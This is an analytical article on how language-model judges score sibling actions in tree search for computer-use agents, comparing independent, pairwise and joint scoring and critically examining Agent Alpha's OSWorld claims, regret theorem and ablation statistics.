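# Judging sibling actions by comparison: whether language-model judges become less anchored and less biased than when they score each action alone

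## How a language model judges an agent's possible actions

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess what a model has written or done. Developers use judges to grade summaries, rank chatbots and guide software agents as they work. A judge can score candidates one at a time or compare several together. Psychologists faced the same choice with human raters a century ago. The choice matters for agents that rely on a judge to pick their next action, because the judge's errors can lead them to pick a worse one.

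### The agent and its late reward

A computer-use agent operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. At each step, the agent takes a screenshot, and a model that reads both images and text picks an action, such as clicking a point or typing a phrase. The computer carries out the action, and the next step begins with a new screenshot. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches its step limit.

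*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such agents, with 369 tasks in real applications. Each task comes with a script that inspects the machine after the agent stops. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie data. The script gives a sparse reward, meaning one that stays at zero until the last step. The final reward is 1 for success and sometimes a fraction for partial success.

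Suppose a user wants Bing as the default search engine in Chrome. From the opening screen the agent might:

- open the browser's menu,
- type the address of the search settings page,
- go to Bing's home page.

These are sibling actions, alternatives that start from the same state. The last one looks relevant but achieves nothing, because visiting Bing doesn't change any setting. The reward is zero after all three, so we can't tell from it that the last action is useless.

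Trying actions at random until something succeeds helps little. In *Agent Alpha*, Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) ran a search agent on this task with three candidate actions per state, and it found the solution five levels down. Three choices at each of five levels make 243 paths. If only one of them succeeded, a random walk would find it once in 243 tries on average, and the failed tries would give it no way to tell one failure from another. Real screens offer far more than three actions, and outside a benchmark there is usually no script to check whether the task succeeded.

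The search needs an estimate of how promising a half-finished attempt is. A multimodal judge, which reads images such as screenshots as well as text, can supply one. The judge receives the user's instruction, the action, and the screen before and after it, and returns an assessment. Some systems train a separate model for this job and others prompt the same model that proposes the actions, according to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

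### One round of tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go, chooses which unfinished attempts to explore further. It keeps a tree in which each node is a state of the computer and each branch is an action. The opening screen is the root, and sibling actions branch from the same node. The search also has to return to earlier states to try different branches, which is easier on a virtual machine because saved snapshots can restore those states.

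Each round has four steps. In the selection step the search starts at the root and moves down the tree, at every node taking the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

This rule is called UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". $Q(s,a)$ is the average value so far of taking action $a$ from state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken $a$ from $s$, and $c$ is a constant the designer picks. The square-root term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries an action and grows slowly while the search tries others.

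Here is the Bing task after six rounds, with invented values between 0 and 1 and with $c$ at 0.5.

| Sibling action | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the menu | 3 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Type the settings address | 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Go to Bing's home page | 1 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

The search chooses the settings address because it has tried the menu more often, even though the menu has the better average. It then follows the settings branch to a state where it has not yet tried any actions. In this example, that state is the settings page with the list of search engines open.

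In the expansion step, the agent proposes new actions from this state, such as choosing Bing, scrolling the list or closing it, and each becomes a child node. The judge then assesses the children in the evaluation step. For example, it might value choosing Bing at 0.85.

The last step, the backup, updates every ancestor with the new value $v$. The standard rule adds one to each visit count $N$ and then moves the average $Q$ by $(v - Q)/N$. For the settings address, the count goes from 2 to 3 and the average from 0.55 to 0.65. Some searches keep the highest value seen instead of the average, which would give the same branch a value of 0.85. Under that rule, a single score that is too high stays until a higher one replaces it, while averaging dilutes it over later visits.

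The table also shows that a small change in one action's average can change the search's choice. If the settings address had averaged 0.50 instead of 0.55, its sum would have dropped to 0.97 and the search would have opened the menu. If the judge had scored all three siblings 0.05 lower, the choice would have stayed the same, because selection depends on the differences between siblings. A judge can get those differences badly wrong even when each score looks reasonable on its own.

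### Three ways to ask the judge

With independent scoring, also called absolute or pointwise scoring, the judge scores one candidate action per call. Three calls about the Bing task might return 0.7 for the menu, 0.7 for the settings address and 0.4 for Bing's home page. No call contains information about the other two actions, so the scores are comparable only if the judge applies the same standard every time.

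In pairwise comparison, the judge is given two candidate actions together and either picks the better one or rates both. It might pick the settings address over the menu because the address leads to the right page in one step. Judges often favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. The usual precaution is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) did in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

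With joint scoring, the judge sees all the sibling actions together in one call and returns a score for each, such as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. These scores have the same form as independent scores, so the search can use them directly.

The formats differ a good deal in how many calls they need for $k$ siblings:

| Format | Calls for k siblings | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | k | 3 | 5 |
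| Pairwise comparison, one order | k(k − 1)/2 | 3 | 10 |
| Pairwise comparison, both orders | k(k − 1) | 6 | 20 |
| Joint scoring | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search that expands 20 nodes with five children each would make 100 calls with independent scoring, 400 with pairwise comparison in both orders and 20 with joint scoring. Joint calls are longer, so the number of calls is only part of the compute required. If every call includes the starting screenshot plus one screenshot per candidate, five siblings require ten images with independent scoring and six with joint scoring, but the judge has to distinguish all six within one prompt.

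Pairwise verdicts need one more step, because the search wants a number for each action and has only a list of wins and losses. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate $i$ a hidden strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ to

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two actions of equal strength are equally likely to win, and an action whose strength is 1.1 higher than the other's wins about three times in four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. The model can also use probabilities if the judge reports those instead of plain verdicts. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, first average the probabilities from the two orders in which a pair can be shown. If the judge gives the menu a 0.7 probability of beating the settings address when the menu comes first and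 0.5 when it comes second, they enter 0.6 into the model.

The model can also work from a subset of the pairs, which matters when there are hundreds of items, as in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), but much less for three or five siblings. However many items there are, the formula uses only the differences between their strengths. Adding the same amount to every strength therefore changes nothing, and the fitted values don't show whether three actions are all good or all bad. No set of strengths can fit a judge that prefers the menu to the settings address, the settings address to Bing's home page, and Bing's home page to the menu.

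In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to build a scale from comparisons. He began by observing that a person's impression of the same handwriting sample changes from one occasion to the next. A generous mood raises the impression of both samples in a pair, so the difference between them remains. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which one unusually fine sample lowers the impression of the other and exaggerates the difference.

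Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, brought both kinds of judgment into language-model search. Their "value" evaluator assesses each partial solution in a separate prompt, with a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure" or "impossible". Their "vote" evaluator puts the competing partial solutions into one prompt and has the model pick the most promising. They suggest voting where success is hard to value directly, as with the coherence of a piece of prose. A vote is coarser than joint scoring because the winner gets 1 and every other candidate gets 0, however good it is.

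### Faults of absolute scores, and anchoring

Absolute scores can go wrong in several ways that are easy to lump together, and they do different damage to a search.

Constant leniency means that the judge adds roughly the same amount to every score. If the three Bing actions deserve 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 but get 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, their order and spacing stay the same, and UCT chooses as before. Leniency causes problems when the search compares a score with a fixed threshold. For example, one of the search procedures in *Tree of Thoughts* abandons a branch whose value falls below a threshold, so with a lenient judge it would keep exploring branches it should abandon.

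Drift means that the same action gets a different number on another call. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 score each passage of text five times from 1 to 10 and found a standard deviation of about 0.56 points on average, which they considered consistent. For grading whole passages it probably is. For siblings it may not be. If two actions truly differ by half a point and each score carries an independent, bell-shaped error of that size, the worse action comes out ahead about one time in four. (Scores of screenshots could of course drift more or less than scores of prose.)

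Score compression means that scores fall within a narrow band. This doesn't affect the ranking if the scores are exact, since 0.61 is still higher than 0.60. The ranking becomes less reliable when drift is as large as the gaps between scores, or when the judge scores in whole numbers and small gaps become ties. Wang and colleagues measured how often ties occur on a benchmark of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. When scoring each answer alone from 1 to 9, GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%. With a 99-point scale, Llama's ties fell to 24%, but GPT-4o's rose to 20%.

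A language-model judge assigns a probability to every possible score but normally reports only the most probable one. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities, the averages identified the better answer in 72% of the pairs that GPT-4o had tied on the 9-point scale. Part of the compression therefore comes from reporting only the most probable score, and averaging can fix that part without showing the judge a second candidate.

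Anchoring is a different fault, in which a number or item seen earlier pulls a judgment towards it, even if it carries no information. The classic demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose number was 10, and 45 among those whose number was 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

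The anchor can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

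Leniency, drift and compression can all appear when the prompt contains only one action. Anchoring requires something earlier that shifts the judgment in a definite direction, so researchers can test for it by keeping the action fixed, changing an irrelevant earlier number, and checking whether the score follows. In an independent call, the anchor might be an example score in the instructions. In a joint call, it might also be the first sibling's score, which the judge has already written. A high first score could then raise the second, while Thurstone's contrast effect would lower it.

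## The case for judging sibling actions together

Agent Alpha, the search agent from the Bing example, relies on joint scoring. Tang and colleagues claim that joint scoring gives the search a clearer signal about which sibling is better, and that it "significantly reduces estimation bias and anchoring effects" compared with scoring each action alone. They have some experimental support for the first claim but did not test the second.

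### The argument

One argument for judging sibling actions together is that independent scores are unstable. A judge that scores one action at a time may apply the scale differently from call to call, and it may be overconfident or hedge too much. Small changes to the prompt can also shift the score. These shifts do the most harm when siblings are similar, because they can easily exceed the difference between them.

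Suppose the settings address deserves a score of 0.6 and the menu 0.5. If the judge scores them in separate calls and is 0.1 too strict with the settings address and 0.1 too generous with the menu, the order reverses. A single call that covers both actions should be about equally strict with both, so the settings address would still score higher.

That argument is reasonable for drift and for leniency that changes between calls. It doesn't obviously extend to anchoring, because a joint call contains more possible anchors. Tang and colleagues mention anchoring in their introduction but never define it or return to it.

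Their evidence for the premise is also weaker than it looks. To support the claim that language models score unstably, they cite Lorentz (2016), *Using evaluation functions in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. That paper is about game search, where an evaluation function is a formula that rates a position, so it can't have measured how language models score screenshots. For the sensitivity to small prompt changes, they cite a survey of language-model judges by Gu and colleagues (2024), which is at least on the right subject. The premise is still plausible, since Yao and colleagues measured drift in GPT-4's scores and Wang and colleagues found frequent ties, though both worked with text.

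### From screenshots to scores

Agent Alpha carries out all the sibling actions before judging any of them, so the judge sees what each action did to the screen. It then judges them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model writes a caption for each action from the screenshots before and after it. The system marks clicks on the screenshots with a red circle, pointer movements with a blue circle and drags with a green line. For mouse actions, it also adds a close-up of the area around the pointer. The model has to list the changes the action caused, leave out irrelevant ones such as the clock advancing, and never assume that the action worked. For Bing's home page, a good caption would record that the page loaded and that nothing else changed.

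The joint judge relies partly on captions, each written in a separate call that covers only one action. If a caption misses a dialog box that opened, the judge can still detect the box in the screenshot, but it has to contradict the caption. Captions also add model calls. Judging five siblings jointly takes six calls, five for captioning and one for scoring. An independent judge that used the same captions would need ten.

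In the second stage, the judge gets one prompt with the user's instruction, the starting screenshot, and each sibling's caption and final screenshot. It has to assess whether each action brings the task closer to completion, is relevant, and shows visible progress. Visible proof takes priority over captions and the agent's own claims of success. For example, if the agent ran a command to check a file, the judge should give a high score only if the command's output appears on the screen.

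The scores run from −1 to 1, with a verbal description for each band:

| Score | Description, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The task is complete or nearly so |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | Significant progress |
| 0 to 0.5 | Some progress |
| −0.5 to 0 | Little or no progress, or the wrong direction |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | Harmful or completely wrong |

These descriptions make Agent Alpha's judge a hybrid of relative and absolute scoring, although Tang and colleagues present the method as relative assessment. A judge that follows the bands can score all five siblings below zero if all five are useless, which a purely relative judge couldn't do. The search needs an absolute scale because it later compares scores from different parts of the tree, which came from different calls.

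The prompt also requires the judge to look for subtle differences between siblings that seem very similar, such as an unnecessary step or a slightly better-looking result, and to score them differently. Identical scores are acceptable only for siblings that are "absolutely indistinguishable". Agent Alpha removes near-duplicates before the judge scores them, so it keeps only one of two proposed clicks that are two pixels apart on the same button. But a click on a menu and a keyboard shortcut that opens the same menu would both remain, and the judge would have to find a reason to prefer one, even though both lead to the same screen.

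The judge returns only a list of numbers. The prompt illustrates the format with the scores 0.8, −0.5 and −0.6, listed with the highest first, which carry no information about the actions. These examples precede every judgment and could anchor the judge's scores. The first score the judge writes could also anchor the later ones.

Position bias is a related problem. Tang and colleagues don't describe shuffling the siblings or repeating the call in another order, so any such bias directly affects the search. The agent proposes its actions one after another, often starting with the most probable. If the prompt keeps that order, a judge that merely favours the first sibling will tend to agree with the agent's own first choice. That choice is often decent, so the bias might even look like good judgment.

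### How the search uses the scores

Each sibling's score becomes the starting value $Q$ of its node. Agent Alpha then uses a max backup, so every ancestor keeps the highest value seen. To choose the next branch, the search takes the action with the highest value of

$$M_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $M_a$ is the highest score found so far under action $a$, $n_a$ is the number of visits to that action, and $n$ is the total number of visits to all the siblings. Tang, Chen and Lan call this rule Alpha-UCT. Unlike the UCT rule, it uses the highest score instead of the average, and it has no logarithm, so the bonus for rarely visited actions grows faster.

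In the Bing task, suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the judge scores the menu 0.3, the settings address 0.6 and Bing's home page −0.2. With no visits yet, all the bonuses are zero, so the search picks the settings address. If the best action it finds there scores 0.7, the settings branch rises to 0.7. The sums are then 0.80 for the menu and 1.05 for the settings address, so the search returns to the settings. Suppose this visit and the next find only poor actions. The branch still keeps its 0.7, but after three visits its sum is 1.13 and the menu's is 1.17, so the search tries the menu. If the judge had scored the menu 0.5 at the start, the search would have switched one visit earlier.

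The example doesn't fit one of the reasons Tang and colleagues give for the max backup. They argue that averaging lets high values from earlier on a path hide evidence that an action was wrong. But under a max backup, that evidence doesn't change the value, and only the visit count eventually turns the search away. Their other reason is more convincing. The agent needs only one successful path, and averaging penalises a good branch for every failed attempt inside it.

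The max backup also makes the judge's overestimates matter more, because it passes the largest one up the tree. A search with 20 rounds and five siblings per round produces up to 100 scores. If 100 equally good actions each get a score with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.25 too high on average. A joint judge that made fewer large overestimates would therefore help Agent Alpha more than it would help a search that averages scores.

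### The regret theorem

Regret is the total value that a search loses by not choosing the best action every time. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the regret after $T$ choices at a node:

$$R_T \le \sum_{i \ne i^*}\left(\frac{8\,e_i}{g_i}\ln T + \frac{16}{3}\ln T + 2g_i\right)$$

The sum covers every action except the best one, $i^*$. The gap $g_i$ is how far action $i$ falls short of the best, and $e_i$ is the average squared error when the agent predicts the action's score in advance. Better predictions make the first term smaller, so the paper concludes that Agent Alpha searches more efficiently than standard UCT.

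In the proof, the "best" action is the one with the highest expected score from the judge. Suppose the judge gives Bing's home page 0.6 on average and the settings address 0.4. Each visit to the settings address then counts as a loss of 0.2, and a search with very low regret would spend nearly all its time on Bing's home page, where it can't complete the task. The theorem is about finding the actions the judge scores highly, not about whether those scores are right. The analysis uses comparison between siblings only as a reason why scores depend on one another.

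Even as a result about search, the proof has little bearing on the agent that Tang, Chen and Lan built. It covers a rule that uses average scores, but the agent uses the max rule. They acknowledge the difference and say they chose the max rule for "engineering stability". Also, if scores stay fixed, Alpha-UCT as printed keeps giving a worse action a constant share of the visits. With $c$ at 0.5 and two actions whose scores differ by 0.5, the worse one gets about 22% of the visits however long the search runs, so regret grows linearly with $T$ rather than logarithmically.

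The limit is also too loose for a search of this length. The proof assumes scores between 0 and 1, so 20 choices can lose at most 20 in total. But at $T = 20$, the middle term alone is about 16 for each inferior action, or 64 for four of them. The prediction error that is supposed to shrink has not been measured either. The prediction in the proof corresponds to the agent's "reflection", a text in which the agent describes the attempt as off track, on track or finished. The agent isn't prompted to predict a score.

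### Results on OSWorld

With GPT-5.2 as its model, Agent Alpha completed 77.29% of OSWorld tasks. The strongest of the seven baselines, Agent S3, completed 72.58%, close to the human figure of about 72%. Agent S3 runs a task several times from start to finish and then picks the best run. Tang and colleagues called their result a new state of the art, but they left out the 76.26% that AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) had reported the previous October. Agent Alpha's lead over that result is about one point, compared with nearly five over Agent S3.

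The Agent S3 entry used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so the 4.7-point difference combines the effects of the search and the models. In a second comparison, both agents used GPT-5-mini. Agent Alpha completed 64.27% of the tasks and Agent S3 completed 54.29%. The abstract describes the gain as coming "under equivalent compute", yet Agent Alpha took 1,116 seconds on average for a successful task and Agent S3 took 313. Agent S3 chose among three runs here, compared with ten in its leaderboard entry, so it could also have used more time.

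The gains are uneven across applications. Of the tasks that Agent S3 failed, Agent Alpha solved all six in the code editor VS Code and 11 of 12 in the image editor GIMP, but only 7 of the 58 that involve several applications. After a long unsuccessful search, Agent Alpha gets a warning that the task may be impossible, with examples from the same two programs: VS Code can't open several workspaces in one window, and GIMP can't edit videos. OSWorld includes tasks that are impossible by design, so these hints may account for some of the gain. They wouldn't explain a difference between two judges if both versions of the agent had the same hints.

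OSWorld scores have since risen. R&D World (2026) listed 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. In August a Chinese system, Shizai Agent, topped the leaderboard with 90.2%, according to a Hangzhou news report, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026). Scores vary considerably with the set-up. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5 83.4%, while Simular (2026) describes its own agent's 73.66% as matching the same model. These figures differ by about ten points for the same model, so leaderboard positions can't isolate a judge's contribution.

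*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is also a harder test, with 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of them and scored 54.8% with partial credit. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 72.6%, which may include partial credit. Agent Alpha's successful runs with GPT-5-mini averaged eight steps, so we can learn little from its results about judging siblings in tasks that take hundreds of steps.

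### The comparison with an independent judge

The most relevant evidence is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. All versions used GPT-5-mini, up to 20 rounds of search and up to five siblings per node.

| Judge | Backup | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Highest score | 64.27% |
| Independent | Highest score | 57.96% |
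| Joint | Average score | 45.42% |
| Independent | Average score | Not reported |

Replacing the joint judge with an independent one lowered Agent Alpha's score by 6.3 points, nearly two thirds of its ten-point lead over Agent S3. Replacing the max backup with averaging lowered the score by 18.9 points. That left Agent Alpha nine points behind Agent S3 even with the joint judge, so joint scoring alone did not make the search worthwhile. Without a result for independent scoring with averaging, we can't tell whether joint scoring helps in general or mainly protects a max backup from stray high scores.

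The number of tasks gives a rough idea of how much of the 6.3-point gap could be luck. Agent S3 failed 165 tasks and had a success rate of 54.29%, which implies about 361 tasks in total. That matches the size of OSWorld without the eight Google Drive tasks, which Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave out. The gap is therefore about 23 tasks. If the two versions had attempted separate samples of 361 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

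$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6427 \times 0.3573}{361} + \frac{0.5796 \times 0.4204}{361}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 percentage points. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to 13 points, which just includes no difference at all.

However, both versions attempted the same tasks, so a paired test can compare them using only the tasks that one version solved and the other failed. If there are $d$ such tasks and the version with the joint judge solved 23 more of them than the other, the difference is $23/\sqrt{d}$ standard errors. This is significant at the usual 5% level if $d$ is below about 138.

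Tang and colleagues don't report $d$ for the two judges, but their comparison of Agent Alpha with Agent S3, a quite different agent, gives a rough idea of it. Agent Alpha solved 56 tasks that Agent S3 failed, and its net gain was 36, so it must have failed about 20 that Agent S3 solved, which means the two agents disagreed on about 76 tasks. If the two versions of Agent Alpha disagreed on a similar number, the difference between the judges would be about 2.6 standard errors. The gap is therefore probably real, at least for these two versions on this benchmark, though confirming it would require results for each task.

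The cause of the gap is less clear. The experiment measured only task success, so it doesn't show whether the joint judge was less anchored or less biased, or even whether it picked the better sibling more often. A judge could become more anchored and still raise the success rate if it improved in some other way.

The two judges may also have differed in more than the number of actions they saw. Tang, Chen and Lan print the joint judge's prompt but not the independent judge's, so we don't know whether the independent judge had the same captions, bands or demand for visible proof. The requirement to differentiate between actions couldn't have helped it, because it saw only one action at a time. It may have given many siblings the same score, leaving the search to break ties arbitrarily. An independent judge that averaged over its possible scores, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues,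 would probably break many of those ties and be a stronger baseline.

Tuning may also have favoured the joint judge. Tang and colleagues tried different numbers of siblings and search rounds on OSWorld, and performance levelled off at the values they then used in the ablation. They don't report a similar search for the independent version, which might do better with fewer siblings or more rounds.

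With five siblings per node, joint scoring needs only a fifth as many calls as scoring each action separately, which would have been a reason to use it even if the two methods had equal success rates.

A cleaner experiment wouldn't be hard to run. The joint prompt has a blank for the number of candidates, so setting it to one would create a well-matched independent judge. Running the joint judge without the differentiation requirement would isolate that requirement's effect, and shuffling the siblings would expose position bias. Subgoals such as the 2,800 that Dong collected could help check whether the preferred sibling made progress. No such experiment on Agent Alpha seems to have appeared, nor any public code or independent replication. Tang and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 3 February 2026, and in June a reading list on interface agents still listed it as their only publication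 on the system.

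## Why relative judgments may carry more information

A search chooses between sibling actions by the differences between their scores, so only errors that differ between siblings can reverse their order. The main argument for comparison is that when a judge scores siblings in one prompt, more of its errors affect all the siblings' scores equally.

Comparing two actions can also be easier than scoring one. To score the settings address by itself, a judge needs some idea of how good an action can be at this point in the task. To compare it with the menu, the judge only has to find what differs between the two resulting screens, and a single difference, such as a visible list of search engines, may be enough to decide which action is better.

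Averaging several independent scores provides only one of these two advantages. Like comparison, it reduces errors that vary from call to call, though it requires more calls. But it doesn't make the question easier, so it can't correct a mistake that the judge repeats whenever it sees an action alone.

### A simple error model

Thurstone's point about generous moods applies to a judge's calls as well. Suppose the score of action $i$ in call $k$ is

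$$x_{ik} = q_i + t + c_k + e_{ik}$$

Here $q_i$ is the action's true quality. The offset $t$ is the same for every score in the task, for example because the judge is generous about actions involving browser settings. The offset $c_k$ varies by call, since the judge may apply the scale more strictly in one call than in another. The item error $e_{ik}$ is specific to one action in one call, for example when the judge overlooks a dialog box.

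If actions 1 and 2 get separate calls, the difference between their scores is

$$x_{11} - x_{22} = (q_1 - q_2) + (c_1 - c_2) + (e_{11} - e_{22})$$

The task offset cancels in both formats, so it gives no reason to prefer either. When both actions are judged in the same call, they share the same $c$, which also cancels and leaves only the item errors.

To illustrate the size of this effect with invented numbers, suppose the true gap is 0.2 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the call offset and 0.2 for the item error. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(0.3^2 + 0.2^2)} \approx 0.51$ with separate calls and $\sqrt{2 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$ with a shared call.

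| How the judge assesses two actions | Calls | Better action ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| One separate call per action | 2 | 65% |
| One shared call | 1 | 76% |
| Four separate calls per action, averaged | 8 | 78% |
| Two shared calls, averaged | 2 | 84% |

Independent scoring can therefore match a shared call, but it needs more calls. If $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_e$ are the two standard deviations, matching one shared call takes $1 + \sigma_c^2/\sigma_e^2$ separate calls per action, or 3.25 here. If the call offset had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the number would be 1.25, and one separate call per action would rank the better action first 74% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how much a judge's strictness varies between calls. Tang and colleagues don't report this for Agent Alpha. They could measure it by scoring the same siblings jointly many times and checking how far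 the scores rise and fall together.

The 78% figure also assumes that the judge's item errors are independent across calls. If the judge overlooks the same dialog box every time, averaging removes only the call offsets. In the extreme case where all item errors repeat, four calls per action give 71%, and no number of calls raises this above 76%.

The model leaves out any effect of the siblings on one another. In practice, one action in the prompt might pull another's score up or down, or distract the judge. If the only effect were larger item errors, their standard deviation could rise from 0.2 to about 0.36 before the shared call became worse than separate ones. That margin is fairly wide, but having to keep six screenshots apart may make the judge's errors somewhat larger.

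The cancellation also applies only to actions judged in the same call. For two actions in different parts of the tree, the chance of a correct ranking in this example falls back to 65%.

### What people do when they compare

An old objection to this view is that scores should carry at least as much information as comparisons. Anyone with two scores can tell which is higher, but nobody can recover the scores from the comparison alone. A score from 0 to 100 can also take about a hundred values, while a comparison can take only two.

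Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, with seven experiments, each using 100 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers, chosen at random, gave a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same worker was higher, and counted the errors in both groups.

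| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
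| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For the taglines and the search results, which have no correct answer, the figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, by 2 to 29 percentage points. It was also faster, partly because a pair needs one answer instead of two. The objection fails because people compare two cities' distances by some method other than estimating both and subtracting, and that method is often more accurate.

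The error model doesn't explain this result. Both numbers in a converted pair came from the same worker in the same sitting, so a worker who overestimated every distance by the same amount would still have put them in the right order. The advantage must have come mostly from smaller item errors, which fits the idea that comparing is an easier question. Because each worker scored both items in one sitting, the scoring group was also more like a joint judge than an independent one. If models behave like these workers, asking a judge for a winner could work better than asking it for several numbers in one call, as Agent Alpha does.

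Subjective tasks may benefit differently. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the experiments and found stronger statistical evidence of a difference between direct and converted comparisons for the ages, search results and taglines than for the more factual tasks. The error rates of the two kinds of comparison differed by only 2 to 5 points in those three tasks, so workers may have answered a somewhat different question when they compared, without necessarily being more accurate.

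### When comparing is worth the lost detail

A lower error rate per answer doesn't settle the matter if the aim is to recover each item's value, since every comparison still yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately the best method could estimate the values of $d$ items from $n$ judgments, in the worst case. With scores whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the average squared error per item is

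$$\frac{d\,\sigma_s^2}{n}$$

For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, in which a person perceives the difference between two items with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and reports only its sign. The squared error then lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_p^2}{n}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at most ¼. It shrinks when items can be so far apart that one of them nearly always wins, because we can then learn the order of the items from the results but little about the distance between them.

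Both errors fall in the same way as judgments accumulate, so the choice of format depends on how noisy a single judgment is, not on how many are collected. The theorem gives no usable threshold for that noise, because even with $\kappa$ at ¼, the constants in its two limits are 0.0002 and 80. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise instead, by trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known.

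They also estimated values from the answers of five workers at a time in three of the experiments. For the distances, comparisons cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. For the spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, scores had a slightly lower squared error, 0.350 against 0.358. But comparisons gave a better order in that task. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was 0.28 with comparisons and 0.13 with scores. A tree search needs both accurate values and an accurate order, because it selects siblings by their order and spacing but passes their values up the tree.

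A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), covers two formats closer to those of language-model judges. In one, the rater reports which of two items is better and by how much. In the other, the rater picks the best of several items. Neither format changes how the error falls with more data, provided the number of items shown together stays small. The number is kept small because people struggle to compare many items at once, and the paper cites a recommendation to show no more than seven. Comparing each item only with the next one in a chain gives worse estimates than spreading the comparisons over all pairs.

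However, *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that methods using scores can beat methods using only rankings, even if every rater distorts the scale arbitrarily. The proof assumes that each rater's scores agree with the ranking that rater would give. That assumption is reasonable for peer review, where people spend hours on a few submissions, but the paper makes an exception for quick crowdsourced tasks. A language-model judge could resemble either kind of rater.

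### Comparing half-finished reasoning

An early experiment on this with language models changed how *Tree of Thoughts* evaluated partial solutions. In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024) invoked the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one shouldn't solve a harder problem on the way to an easier one. A search that only needs the most promising partial solution shouldn't have to value them all accurately. Their knockout procedure pairs the partial solutions at random, asks the model which of the two is better, drops the loser and repeats until only a few remain.

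The experiments used GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, on 254 algebra questions from the AQuA dataset, 100 rounds of the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24) and 30 small Sudoku puzzles. One version kept the original search but replaced independent scores with comparisons. Another kept the independent scores but asked for each one several times and took the majority.

| Task | One score | Repeated scores | Pairwise comparison |
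|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 57.1% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| Game of 24 | 34.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| Sudoku | 60.0% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Prompt tokens per AQuA question | 5,415 | 13,459 | 6,299 |
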